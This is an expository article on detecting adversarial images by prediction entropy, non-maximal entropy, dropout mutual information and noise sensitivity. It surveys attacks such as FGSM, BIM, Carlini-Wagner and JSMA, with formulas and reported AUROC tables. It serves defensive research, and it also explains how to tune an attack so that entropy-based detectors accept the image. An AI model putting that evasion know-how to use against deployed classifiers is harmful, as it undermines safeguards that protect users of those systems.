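# Detecting adversarial images from prediction entropy and the number of attack steps needed to flip a classification

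## Adversarial images, the attacks that make them, and what a detector must decide

An adversarial image is an image that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a network that recognises a tiger cat but labels the same photograph a bus after a small, carefully chosen change to the pixel values. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) dates the discovery of the effect in neural networks to 2013. Some engineers retrain classifiers to make them harder to fool. Others leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, a program that examines each incoming image and flags suspicious ones.

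One group of detectors uses quantities that anyone can measure on a trained classifier: the entropy of its prediction (how widely the probability spreads over the classes), the change in the prediction when noise is added to the image, and the number of steps a new attack needs to change the label. All three depend on how close the image is to the border between classes, and attacks differ a good deal in where they leave an image relative to that border.

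### Scores, probabilities and the decision boundary

A classifier with m classes takes an image x, which is a list of pixel values, and computes one number for each class. These numbers are the class scores, or logits, Z₁ to Zₘ. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / (exp(Z₁) + … + exp(Zₘ))

We usually read pᵢ as the probability that the image belongs to class i. The label is the class with the highest score. If the classes cat, dog and fox have scores of 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the label is cat.

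The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores before softmax, which is 2 here. The ratio of the two highest probabilities equals exp(margin), or about 7.4 in the example. When the margin is zero, the top two classes tie. The images where this happens form the decision boundary, and an attacker must move an image across it to change its label.

An image with a small margin can still be far from the boundary, because the margin is a difference in scores and distance is a difference in pixel values. How the two relate depends on how steeply the scores change as the pixels change. For a linear classifier, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows that the distance to the boundary with another class is exactly the gap between the two scores divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Suppose the cat–dog gap of 2 closes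 at a rate of 4 per unit of distance, and the cat–fox gap of 3 closes at a rate of 10. Then the dog boundary is 0.5 away and the fox boundary is 0.3 away, although fox has the lowest score of the three. In a deep network, the formula holds only approximately and only close to the image.

### The attacker's problem

The attacker wants the classifier to give a wrong label but has to keep the perturbation, the difference between the altered image x′ and the original x, small. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) write this as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker searches the images with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ τ for the one that minimises a loss that is low when the classifier errs. The limit τ is a proxy for how much change a person would fail to notice.

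*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines three common measures of perturbation size. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ, the L2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed images, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. In a 28 by 28 greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1, changing four pixels by 0.5 each gives an L0 of 4, an L2 of 1 and an L-infinity of 0.5. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.03 gives an L0 of 784, an L2 of 0.84 and an L-infinity of 0.03. The two perturbations have similar L2 norms, but the first looks like a few specks and the second like a faint haze. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly.

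A targeted attack generally needs a larger change to the image than an untargeted one, because it must produce a wrong label the attacker chose in advance, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner measured the difference on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With one of their best loss functions, the average L2 change was 1.94 towards the wrong digit that was easiest to reach, 3.47 towards a wrong digit picked at random, and 6.03 towards the hardest. The same image can therefore be three times as far from one class boundary as from another, and an untargeted attack in effect searches for the easiest one to cross.

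### Where each attack family leaves the image

The oldest family still in wide use takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here J is the cross-entropy loss, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The attack moves every pixel up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. These small moves suffice because their effects on the score add up. If a linear score has n weights of average magnitude m, the step can shift it by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels for a fixed ε.

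The FGSM formula doesn't take the boundary's location into account, so the image may stop short of the boundary or land well beyond it. Goodfellow and colleagues found both outcomes on MNIST. With ε at 0.25, one of their networks mislabelled 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, so about a tenth never crossed the boundary. Its average confidence on the mislabelled digits was 97.6 per cent, and an image with that much confidence in the wrong class has a margin of at least 3.7. Taking a longer step does not fix the failures. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran FGSM on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The smallest step they tried, 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale, halved the classifier's accuracy, which then stayed at about the same level until ε reached 32.

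Kurakin and colleagues therefore split the step into many small ones and recomputed the gradient each time. Their basic iterative method (BIM) matters twice over, since several detectors run the same update on incoming images in order to measure them. It starts from x₀ = x and repeats

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)))

where α is the step size. The Clip operation pulls any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and also keeps it within the valid range of 0 to 255. They set α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which makes 20 steps for ε = 16. For a targeted attack, the target class takes the place of y and the plus sign before α becomes a minus, so that each step raises the probability of the target.

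*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that uses the same update but starts from a random point within the limit. The names BIM and PGD overlap in practice. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the paper for a widely used software library, describes its BIM as PGD under the L-infinity norm without the random start. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD until the loss stopped rising, which happened after a small number of steps. An attack that keeps raising the loss after the label has changed moves the image further into the wrong class.

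How far the basic iterative method (BIM) pushes an image past the decision boundary depends on its stopping rule. *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022) distinguishes BIM-a, which stops at the first image that fools the classifier, from BIM-b, which runs for a fixed number of steps. BIM-a leaves the image within one small step of the boundary, while BIM-b can push it much farther past. Papers that report results "against BIM" do not always say which version they used.

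Minimum-distortion attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label, rather than the most damaging change within a limit, so the images they produce lie beside the boundary almost by definition. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the classifier as linear around the current image, computes the nearest boundary with the distance formula given earlier, and moves the image there. Real networks are not linear, so the attack repeats this until the label changes. In practice it often converges onto the boundary itself, so it multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the image just across.

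The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of two terms. The first is the squared L2 size of the perturbation. The second, for a target class t, is

max(highest other score − Zₜ, −κ)

This term falls as the target overtakes its rivals and stops falling once the target leads by κ. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0, so the attack gains nothing from going past the boundary. An attacker who sets κ to 10 gets an image with a margin of about 10 in the wrong class, but the perturbation is larger. Because κ controls how far past the boundary the image goes, a detector that catches Carlini-Wagner images at κ = 0 may well miss them at a higher setting. The attack is slow. In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner set the weight between the two terms using 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 steps of gradient descent.

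Sparse attacks limit how many pixels they change. The best known is the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). It computes how each pixel affects every class, picks a pixel whose change raises the target class's score while lowering the others, changes it by a fixed amount, and repeats. The attack stops as soon as the classifier outputs the target label or the perturbation reaches its limit. A successful JSMA image is therefore at most one pixel change past the decision boundary, though that change can be large.

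All the attacks described so far need the classifier's gradients, but query-based attacks use only its outputs. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image, rejecting any step that would restore the correct label, so it finishes next to the boundary. It needs more queries than gradient-based attacks, but its changes to the image can be just as small. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, its median squared change per pixel value was 5.6 millionths, compared with 5.8 millionths for DeepFool and 7.5 millionths for Carlini-Wagner.

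*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that uses the class scores. It tries square patches of change at random positions and keeps the whole perturbation close to the maximum allowed size. The image therefore ends up near the limit on perturbation size, which is different from the decision boundary. The attack reduces the true class's score minus the highest other score, as *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) explains. The label flips when this difference passes zero, and how far past the decision boundary the image ends up again depends on when the attacker stops.

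Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, quantified some of these positions. They attacked 100 test images from each of two datasets in four ways, then used the CLEVER score, a published robustness estimate, to estimate the smallest change that would alter each image's label. A low score means that the boundary is close.

| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.56 | 0.385 |
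| FGSM | 0.109 | 0.274 |
| BIM | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| JSMA | 0.055 | 0.013 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

The Carlini-Wagner images lay almost on the boundary, as the design of the attack would suggest. On CIFAR-10, however, the FGSM images were on average nearly as far from the boundary as genuine ones, and the uncertainty ranges of the two averages overlapped. The BIM images lay close to the boundary under the settings that Zhao and colleagues used, so iterated attacks do not always push images far past it.

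### Accept or flag

A detector must accept or flag each image without being told whether anyone has altered it. Usually it computes a suspicion score and flags the image when the score exceeds a threshold. It does not have to recover the correct label or catch the classifier's ordinary mistakes. For example, the CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and Wagner attacked classified 80 per cent of test images correctly. The remaining fifth were mislabelled but genuine, so flagging them would count as an error.

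The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the choice of attack. An uninformed attacker knows the classifier but not the detector, and runs one of the attacks above. An informed attacker knows both, and can look for an image that fools the classifier and also gets a low suspicion score. Yu and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew that the detector tested images with random noise. They added noise resistance to the attack's loss, which pushed the images away from the boundary and deep into the wrong class.

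Papers define "white-box" differently. Yu and colleagues call the uninformed attacker "gray-box" and the informed one "white-box". Zhao and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything about the classifier, and they call attacks tailored to the detector "adaptive". A high score against "white-box attacks" may therefore come from a much easier test in one paper than in another.

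Three measures summarise how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of adversarial images it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine images it wrongly flags. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

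Suppose five genuine images get suspicion scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and four adversarial images get 0.35, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags three of the four adversarial images and one of the five genuine ones, so its detection rate is 75 per cent and its false positive rate is 20 per cent. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but cuts the detection rate to 50 per cent. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the fraction of pairs of one adversarial and one genuine image in which the adversarial image has the higher score, which here is 17 of 20, or 0.85.

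A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, because a detector that flags every image catches every attack. Yu and colleagues' detector caught 49 per cent of adversarial images in the worst case against informed attackers on ImageNet, while flagging 20 per cent of genuine images. AUROC lets researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold, but it gives weight to thresholds that no operator would accept, so two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different detection rates at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

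## Measuring the entropy of the prediction

Prediction entropy is cheap to measure, because a detector can compute it from the probabilities that the classifier outputs anyway. For an output with probabilities p₁ to pₘ over m classes, it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₘ ln pₘ)

A class with zero probability adds nothing to the sum. The natural logarithm gives H in nats, and a base-2 logarithm gives it in bits, which makes every value 1.44 times larger. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. It is highest when all m classes are equally likely, where it equals ln m. This maximum is 1.10 nats for three classes, 2.30 for ten, and 6.91 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

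Here are three possible outputs of a three-class classifier:

| Probabilities | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.11 |
| 0.52, 0.47, 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 0.9999, 0.00005, 0.00005 | 9.9 | 0.001 |

Suppose the first output comes from a genuine photograph, the second from an adversarial image that has only just crossed a decision boundary, and the third from one that an attacker has pushed deep into the wrong class. A detector that flags entropy above 0.5 catches the second image but accepts the third, whose entropy is about a hundred times lower than the genuine photograph's. A detector that flags entropy below 0.01 catches the third image but accepts the second.

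With only two classes, the margin determines the entropy exactly. Entropy is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.58 at 1, 0.09 at 4, and 0.0005 at 10. With more classes, entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread, so high entropy does not always mean that an image is close to a decision boundary. If two of ten classes have probability 0.5 each, the image lies on a boundary and its entropy is 0.69. If one class has 0.5 and the other nine share the rest equally, the margin is 2.2 but the entropy is 1.79.

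### The assumption that adversarial images look uncertain

A February 2018 preprint version of *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Pang, Du and Dong, 2017) explains why a classifier is not necessarily less confident about adversarial images than about genuine ones, even though it gets them wrong. High confidence is a good sign of a correct answer when test images resemble the training images. But an attacker can look for images far from the training data, where the classifier extrapolates and its confidence is unreliable.

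The later version of the paper, by Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), shows how much the answer depends on the attack. They trained a 32-layer network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, attacked each in six ways, and used the probability of the top class as the detection score, with low values counting as suspicious. This score is not entropy, but the two are closely related: when the top class has nearly all the probability, entropy must be close to zero. The AUROCs were:

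| First attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.797 | 0.715 |
| BIM | 0.889 | 0.000 |
| BIM towards the least likely class | 0.984 | 0.164 |
| JSMA | 0.986 | 0.992 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 10 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

An AUROC of 0.000 means that practically every adversarial image had a higher top probability than practically every genuine one, so the detector separated the two groups almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. If it had treated high confidence as suspicious, it would have scored close to 1 on BIM but close to 0 on ordinary Carlini-Wagner images, so no single direction works for both attacks on CIFAR-10.

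The two Carlini-Wagner rows differ in only one attack setting, but changing it lowers the AUROC from nearly perfect to zero. It is therefore hard to predict the entropy of an attack's images from its name without knowing the settings. The dataset also matters, since BIM images produced low-confidence predictions on MNIST and very high-confidence predictions on CIFAR-10.

The good results in the table probably overstate the detector's performance somewhat, because Pang and colleagues kept only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. Their CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 7 per cent of genuine test images. A detector in practical use would have to handle those images too, and the network would have low confidence in many of them even without an attack.

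In larger photographs, confidence also distinguished adversarial images from genuine ones for some attacks but not others. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space*, attacked a 34-layer network on ImageNet and another network on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories. They measured confidence by the margin and compared its distribution over 500 genuine images with that over adversarial ones. DDN and EAD, two attacks that make very small changes, produced images with noticeably lower margins than genuine images. PGD, which makes larger changes, produced images with high margins. Chen and colleagues concluded that confidence helps detect small perturbations, and they looked for traces in the pixels to detect large ones.

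The overlap is considerable even for small perturbations. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to detect ImageNet attacks from the class scores alone. It was right for 75.8 per cent of images with the DDN attack and 60.6 per cent with Carlini-Wagner at κ = 1, where guessing would give 50 per cent on an even mix of genuine and adversarial images. The classifier labelled only 78 per cent of genuine ImageNet photographs correctly, so many of them probably had small margins too.

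Chen and colleagues extracted more information from the confidence by measuring how it changes with the pixels. They took the loss −ln p, where p is the probability of the predicted class, computed its gradient with respect to every pixel, and gave the absolute values to a second network. That network reached 91.1 per cent on DDN and 68.5 per cent on Carlini-Wagner. The gradient reflects how steeply the scores change with the pixels, which the margin leaves out. But the method requires a backward pass through the classifier and a detector trained on adversarial images, whereas an entropy threshold needs neither.

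### Low-entropy misclassification

Engineers often use low entropy as a sign that a prediction is reliable. This is reasonable for genuine images but not for PGD images, as Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) show in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*. They grouped images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by prediction entropy and measured the error rate in each group. For genuine images, the error rate rose with entropy. For PGD images, it was high even in the groups with the lowest entropy, a pattern they call low-entropy misclassification.

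They also reported that stronger attacks produce lower entropy. They compared seven attacks, including FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, and ran most of them at two perturbation limits, 4 and 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. On all three datasets, attacks with a higher classification loss tended to produce images with lower entropy. This is a correlation across different attacks, so it doesn't show how entropy changes as one attack, such as PGD, gets stronger.

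Part of the correlation arises because Ma and colleagues measured attack strength by cross-entropy loss, the same quantity that FGSM and PGD raise. In a two-class problem, an adversarial image on the boundary has a loss of 0.69 and an entropy of 0.69. If the attacker pushes it further until the loss is 5, the true class has a probability of 0.7 per cent and the entropy is 0.04. In every two-class problem, higher loss past the boundary means lower entropy. With more classes, the probability could be spread over several wrong classes, which would keep the entropy high, so the correlation also suggests that strong attacks usually concentrate the probability in a single wrong class.

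Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool images were exceptions. Their entropies were closer to those of genuine images, and on CIFAR-100 the adversarial and genuine images were mixed together. Ma and colleagues say that using a threshold therefore misclassifies most of these adversarial images as genuine. Among PGD images with entropy above 0.6, the error rate rose with entropy, as it does for genuine images.

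Ma and colleagues used these findings mainly to repair images. Their method changes a suspicious image to raise its entropy, which moves it back towards the decision boundary, and then changes it again to lower the entropy, in the hope that it ends up in the correct class. Before the repair, a screening step accepts an image as genuine and leaves it alone if its entropy is below the average for genuine images and a second measurement, such as how consistently the classifier labels rotated copies, is also below its average.

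This screening step treats low entropy as a sign that an image is clean, although the same paper shows that many adversarial images have very low entropy. The second measurement therefore has to catch these images. On CIFAR-10, the combined screen had a detection accuracy of 82.6 to 88.4 per cent across seven attacks, with FGSM the hardest to detect. Because the two measurements were used together, we can infer little from these figures about entropy alone.

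### Leaving out the winning class

Confidence failed as a way to detect adversarial images, so Pang and colleagues proposed a different kind of entropy, called non-maximal entropy. They remove the top class, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and take the entropy of the result. This measures how evenly the remaining probability is spread across the other classes, regardless of how much remains.

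For the output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the two losing classes become 0.5 and 0.5, and the non-maximal entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two classes. The output (0.9999, 0.00005, 0.00005) gives exactly the same value, although its ordinary entropy is a hundred times lower. For (0.52, 0.47, 0.01), the losing classes become 0.979 and 0.021, and the value falls to 0.10. If p is the top probability, ordinary entropy splits into two parts:

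H = [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] + (1 − p) × non-maximal entropy

The first part depends only on the probability of the top class. The second part shrinks to almost nothing when that probability is high, so when an attack has produced a confident prediction, ordinary entropy barely reflects how the remaining probability is spread among the other classes.

An attacker's shortest way across a decision boundary usually raises the score of one rival class above the other rivals. This makes the probabilities of the losing classes uneven and lowers the non-maximal entropy. A detector that rejects low values therefore forces the attacker to raise all the rivals together, which takes a larger perturbation. Pang and colleagues proved a limiting case, in which the losing classes of a genuine image have exactly equal probabilities and the attacker may not change the non-maximal entropy. When such an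 image reaches the boundary, all m classes have probability 1/m. With ten classes, the top probability is 0.1, which any test for low confidence would catch.

The argument depends on genuine images having nearly equal probabilities for all classes except the predicted one, and ordinary training does not produce this. A network may well give a photograph of a cat a much higher probability of being a dog than a lorry. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, non-maximal entropy had an AUROC of 0.502 against Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0, no better than chance, and 0.273 against JSMA. It did better than confidence on BIM, at 0.646, but this is still weak.

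Pang and colleagues therefore trained the network to give zero probability to the correct class and equal probability to all the others, then reversed the sign of the class scores so that the correct class scored highest. The error rate on CIFAR-10 barely changed, from 7.13 to 7.02 per cent. The AUROC of non-maximal entropy rose to 0.947 against Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0 and to 0.919 against JSMA, but reached only 0.702 against BIM and 0.536 against Carlini-Wagner with κ = 10. Someone who has to protect an already trained classifier can't use this improvement, and even with retraining, the most confident adversarial images remain hard to detect.

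### Disagreement between repeated passes

A prediction can have high entropy because the image is ambiguous, like a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, or because the image is unlike anything in the training data, so training did not determine the answer. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, argued that only the second cause is a reason to suspect an adversarial image, and that entropy cannot distinguish the two.

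Their alternative uses dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network. Engineers normally apply it only during training. Smith and Gal left it on and ran each image through the network repeatedly, which gives a slightly different output every time. They then computed

mutual information = entropy of the average output − average entropy of the outputs

The first term, the predictive entropy, measures total uncertainty. The second measures the network's uncertainty within a typical pass. The difference is large when each pass is confident but the passes disagree.

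Suppose there are two classes and two passes. If both passes give (0.5, 0.5), the average output is also (0.5, 0.5). The predictive entropy and the average entropy of the passes are both 0.69, so the mutual information is zero. If one pass gives (0.99, 0.01) and the other gives (0.01, 0.99), the average output and the predictive entropy are unchanged, but each pass has an entropy of only 0.06, so the mutual information is 0.64. Some earlier detectors measured disagreement by the variance of the probabilities across passes. Smith and Gal showed that this variance is, up to a constant factor, the first term in a series expansion of the mutual information, which may explain why using the variance worked.

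They illustrated the difference by blending pairs of MNIST digits from different classes. Averaging the pixels of two digits gives an unnatural double exposure. Blending them inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, gives a more natural digit that could belong to either class. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information was high for the double exposures and low for the natural-looking digits.

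Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, because it equals predictive entropy minus an average entropy that cannot be negative. An attack that lowers predictive entropy to 0.001 therefore limits mutual information to at most 0.001. Smith and Gal also found images on which the dropout network was confident without good reason. For example, they searched the autoencoder's compressed space and produced a meaningless shape that the network confidently classified as a 2. Combining several separately trained dropout networks removed some of this unjustified confidence.

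Smith and Gal then tested the measures on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, replaced its final layer, applied dropout only to the new part, and used 20 passes per image. The genuine group contained ordinary test photographs and copies with random noise. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which adds a running average of past gradients to BIM. With a limit of 5 on the change to any pixel, the AUROCs were:

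| First attack | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, 20 passes | Mutual information, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| MIM | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| FGSM | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Doubling the limit to 10 made little difference. Smith and Gal concluded that only mutual information was useful, since entropy did worse than chance. But they had treated high entropy as the sign of an adversarial image. If low entropy is treated as the sign instead, each AUROC becomes one minus its value, so entropy over 20 passes would have scored 0.93 against BIM and 0.95 against MIM, both much better than mutual information. The noisy copies may account for part of this, because noise can raise the entropy of genuine images and so widen the gap between them and adversarial images. Still, the result matches the pattern on CIFAR-10, where iterated attacks also produced overconfident images.

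Neither entropy nor mutual information reliably detected FGSM images. Only 56 per cent of the FGSM images changed the dropout network's label, and among those that did, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. Switching whether high or low entropy counts as a sign of an attack does not help much, because an AUROC close to 0.5 stays close to 0.5 when the direction is reversed.

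### Flagging both tails

If some attacks raise entropy and others lower it, a detector can set two limits and flag any image whose entropy falls outside them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, built such a test for two-class classifiers that decide whether a picture is a real photograph or the output of an image generator. Attackers can fool these classifiers with small perturbations, just as they can fool other classifiers.

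Zhang and colleagues first compared prediction entropy for genuine and adversarial inputs on two of these programs, CNNSpot and UnivFD. Two gradient-based attacks, BIM and a variant of PGD called APGD, tended to lead to very low entropy. Two query-based attacks, Square and Pixle (which rearranges pixels), often led to high entropy. The researchers suggest that gradients let an attacker suppress the true class until the program is confident in the wrong one, while query-based attacks push images towards the decision boundary.

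They set the limits separately for each program. In a two-class problem, each limit on entropy corresponds to a margin:

| Program | Lower limit (nats) | Margin at lower limit | Upper limit (nats) | Margin at upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 10⁻¹⁵ | 38 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| UnivFD | 10⁻⁶ | 17 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| NPR | 10⁻²⁵ | 62 | 0.1 | 3.9 |

An entropy of 0.3 is suspicious for CNNSpot and normal for UnivFD, so each classifier needs its own limits. The lower limits also need careful arithmetic, because the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use rounds a probability very close to 1 to exactly 1. A program that computes the other class's probability as 1 − p then gets zero for every margin above about 17, which makes margins of 20 and 60 indistinguishable. Computing the logarithms of the probabilities directly from the class scores avoids the problem.

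Zhang and colleagues' method reverses the label when an image's entropy falls outside the limits. This works because there are only two classes, so if one label is wrong, the other must be right. With ten classes, the detector could only flag the image. Reversal also makes false positives harmful, because it turns a correct label on a genuine image into a wrong one.

The complete method has a second step, which blurs, crops or flips the image and checks whether the output changes, so its results don't measure the entropy limits alone. Averaged over six attacks and four programs, it classified 92 per cent of attacked images correctly on the ProGAN dataset and 84 per cent on GenImage. Accuracy on genuine inputs fell by 0.6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the program and dataset.

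In a further test, Zhang and colleagues chose two attacks meant to leave entropy in the normal range: PGD with a limit of 1 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0. Averaged over the two attacks, the entropy step alone gave correct labels for between 14 and 37 per cent of images, depending on the program and dataset. Adding the second step raised this to between 58 and 91 per cent. Both are standard attacks at low-strength settings, although Zhang and colleagues call them adaptive. An attacker unaware of the detector could choose the same settings to make the perturbation less visible.

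The Carlini-Wagner results for CNNSpot show that an attack designed to make the smallest possible change does not always leave high entropy. With κ = 0 the attacked images should lie almost on the boundary, with entropy near 0.69, far above the upper limit of 0.1. Yet the entropy step gave the correct label for only 4 per cent of the ProGAN images. Since the step reverses every label it flags, nearly all the rest must have had entropies inside the limits, and therefore margins of at least 3.9. CNNSpot's scores may change so steeply near the boundary that a tiny overshoot produces a large margin.

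### What each threshold misses

A detector that flags only high-entropy predictions should catch many adversarial images that lie close to the decision boundary, such as the JSMA and Carlini-Wagner (κ = 0) images on CIFAR-10. It misses images that an attack has pushed deep into the wrong class. Lowering the threshold does not help. For BIM on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC was 0.000, the detector would have to flag practically every genuine image before it caught any adversarial ones.

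A detector that flags only low entropy catches those confident mistakes and misses the images near the boundary. A good classifier can also give a clear, genuine photograph a probability of 0.9999, so the lower limit has to be below the entropy of such images to avoid flagging them. How much room this leaves below the limit depends on the classifier. There was plenty on the CIFAR-10 network of Pang and colleagues, which gave more confident predictions for BIM images than for practically all the genuine ones.

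Using both limits covers both kinds of attack, but the limits have to share the false alarms an operator can accept. If the operator can accept them on 5 per cent of genuine images, allowing 2.5 per cent for each limit makes the detector less sensitive to both high and low entropy than a one-sided test that uses the full 5 per cent for either one.

The detector still misses adversarial images whose entropy is in the normal range. FGSM produces many of them, since its single step may end anywhere. An attacker can also aim for this range deliberately. Suppose a two-class detector accepts entropies between 0.01 and 0.3, which correspond to margins between about 6.6 and 2.3. It would reject Carlini-Wagner images with κ = 0, whose entropy is near 0.69, and those with κ = 10, whose entropy is 0.0005. With κ = 4 the entropy is about 0.09, and the detector accepts the image. The attacker needs a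 rough idea of how confident the classifier normally is, but doesn't need a new method or access to the detector's code.

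## Measuring how confidence changes when the image is disturbed

Two images can have the same prediction entropy, but changing their pixels can affect one prediction much more than the other. A detector measures this by classifying an image before and after disturbing it, then computing a score from the difference between the two predictions. A correct prediction usually depends on large features of the object, which survive a moderate disturbance, while an adversarial prediction depends on a finely tuned pattern of pixel changes that the disturbance may destroy.

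This procedure only requires running the classifier more than once. It needs no gradients and no adversarial images for training. Researchers have tried many disturbances, from adding faint noise to cutting the image into pieces, and several ways of scoring the result.

### The noise score Δ

The simplest disturbance is Gaussian noise. For every pixel value, the detector draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and adds it. If p(x) is the list of m class probabilities for the image x, and η is the noise, the noise score is the L1 distance between the lists before and after:

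Δ = |p₁(x) − p₁(x + η)| + … + |pₘ(x) − pₘ(x + η)|

Δ ranges from 0, when the probabilities stay the same, to 2, when all the probability moves from one class to another. Yu and colleagues combined this kind of noise test with the number of steps a new attack needs to change the label.

Here are the three outputs from the entropy example again, with invented outputs after noise:

| Image | Before noise | After noise | Δ |
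|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine photograph | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial, just past the boundary | 0.52, 0.47, 0.01 | 0.31, 0.67, 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Adversarial, deep in the wrong class | 0.9999, 0.00005, 0.00005 | 0.9998, 0.00015, 0.00005 | 0.0002 |

In the second row, the differences are 0.21, 0.20 and 0.01, totaling 0.42, and the label also changes. A threshold of 0.2 catches this image but accepts the adversarial image in the third row, whose prediction changes even less than the genuine photograph's.

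A single draw of noise may push an image away from the boundary, so detectors usually average Δ over several draws. They should compute Δ for each draw before averaging, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out if the probabilities are averaged first. Suppose a two-class output of (0.6, 0.4) becomes (0.8, 0.2) on one draw and (0.4, 0.6) on the next. Each draw gives Δ = 0.4, but the average of the two noisy outputs is (0.6, 0.4), the same as the original.

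### Why images near the boundary are unstable

If the boundary near an image is flat, only the part of the noise that points directly towards or away from it can change the label. This part has standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The label of an image at distance d from the boundary therefore flips on a share Φ(−d/σ) of draws, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For an image 0.05 from the boundary and another 0.5 from it, the shares are:

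| σ (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Flips at distance 0.05 | Flips at distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 0.05 | 16% | almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 31% | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 16% |
| 1 | 48% | 31% |

Noise that is too weak leaves both the clean and the adversarial image with their original labels, while noise that is too strong often changes both labels, which makes the two images harder to tell apart. The best noise level σ lies between the two images' distances to the decision boundary, so an engineer has to choose it for each classifier and dataset. The exact share of noisy copies that change label will differ from the share calculated for a flat boundary, because real boundaries curve and strong noise makes an image unlike anything in the training data.

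Random noise is an inefficient way to reach a decision boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.1 has an L2 length of about 5.5, but it typically moves the image only 0.1 towards or away from the boundary. An attacker who knows the right direction can move the image that far with a perturbation of length 0.1. This is why a genuine photograph can keep its classification under visible grain but lose it after a much smaller adversarial change.

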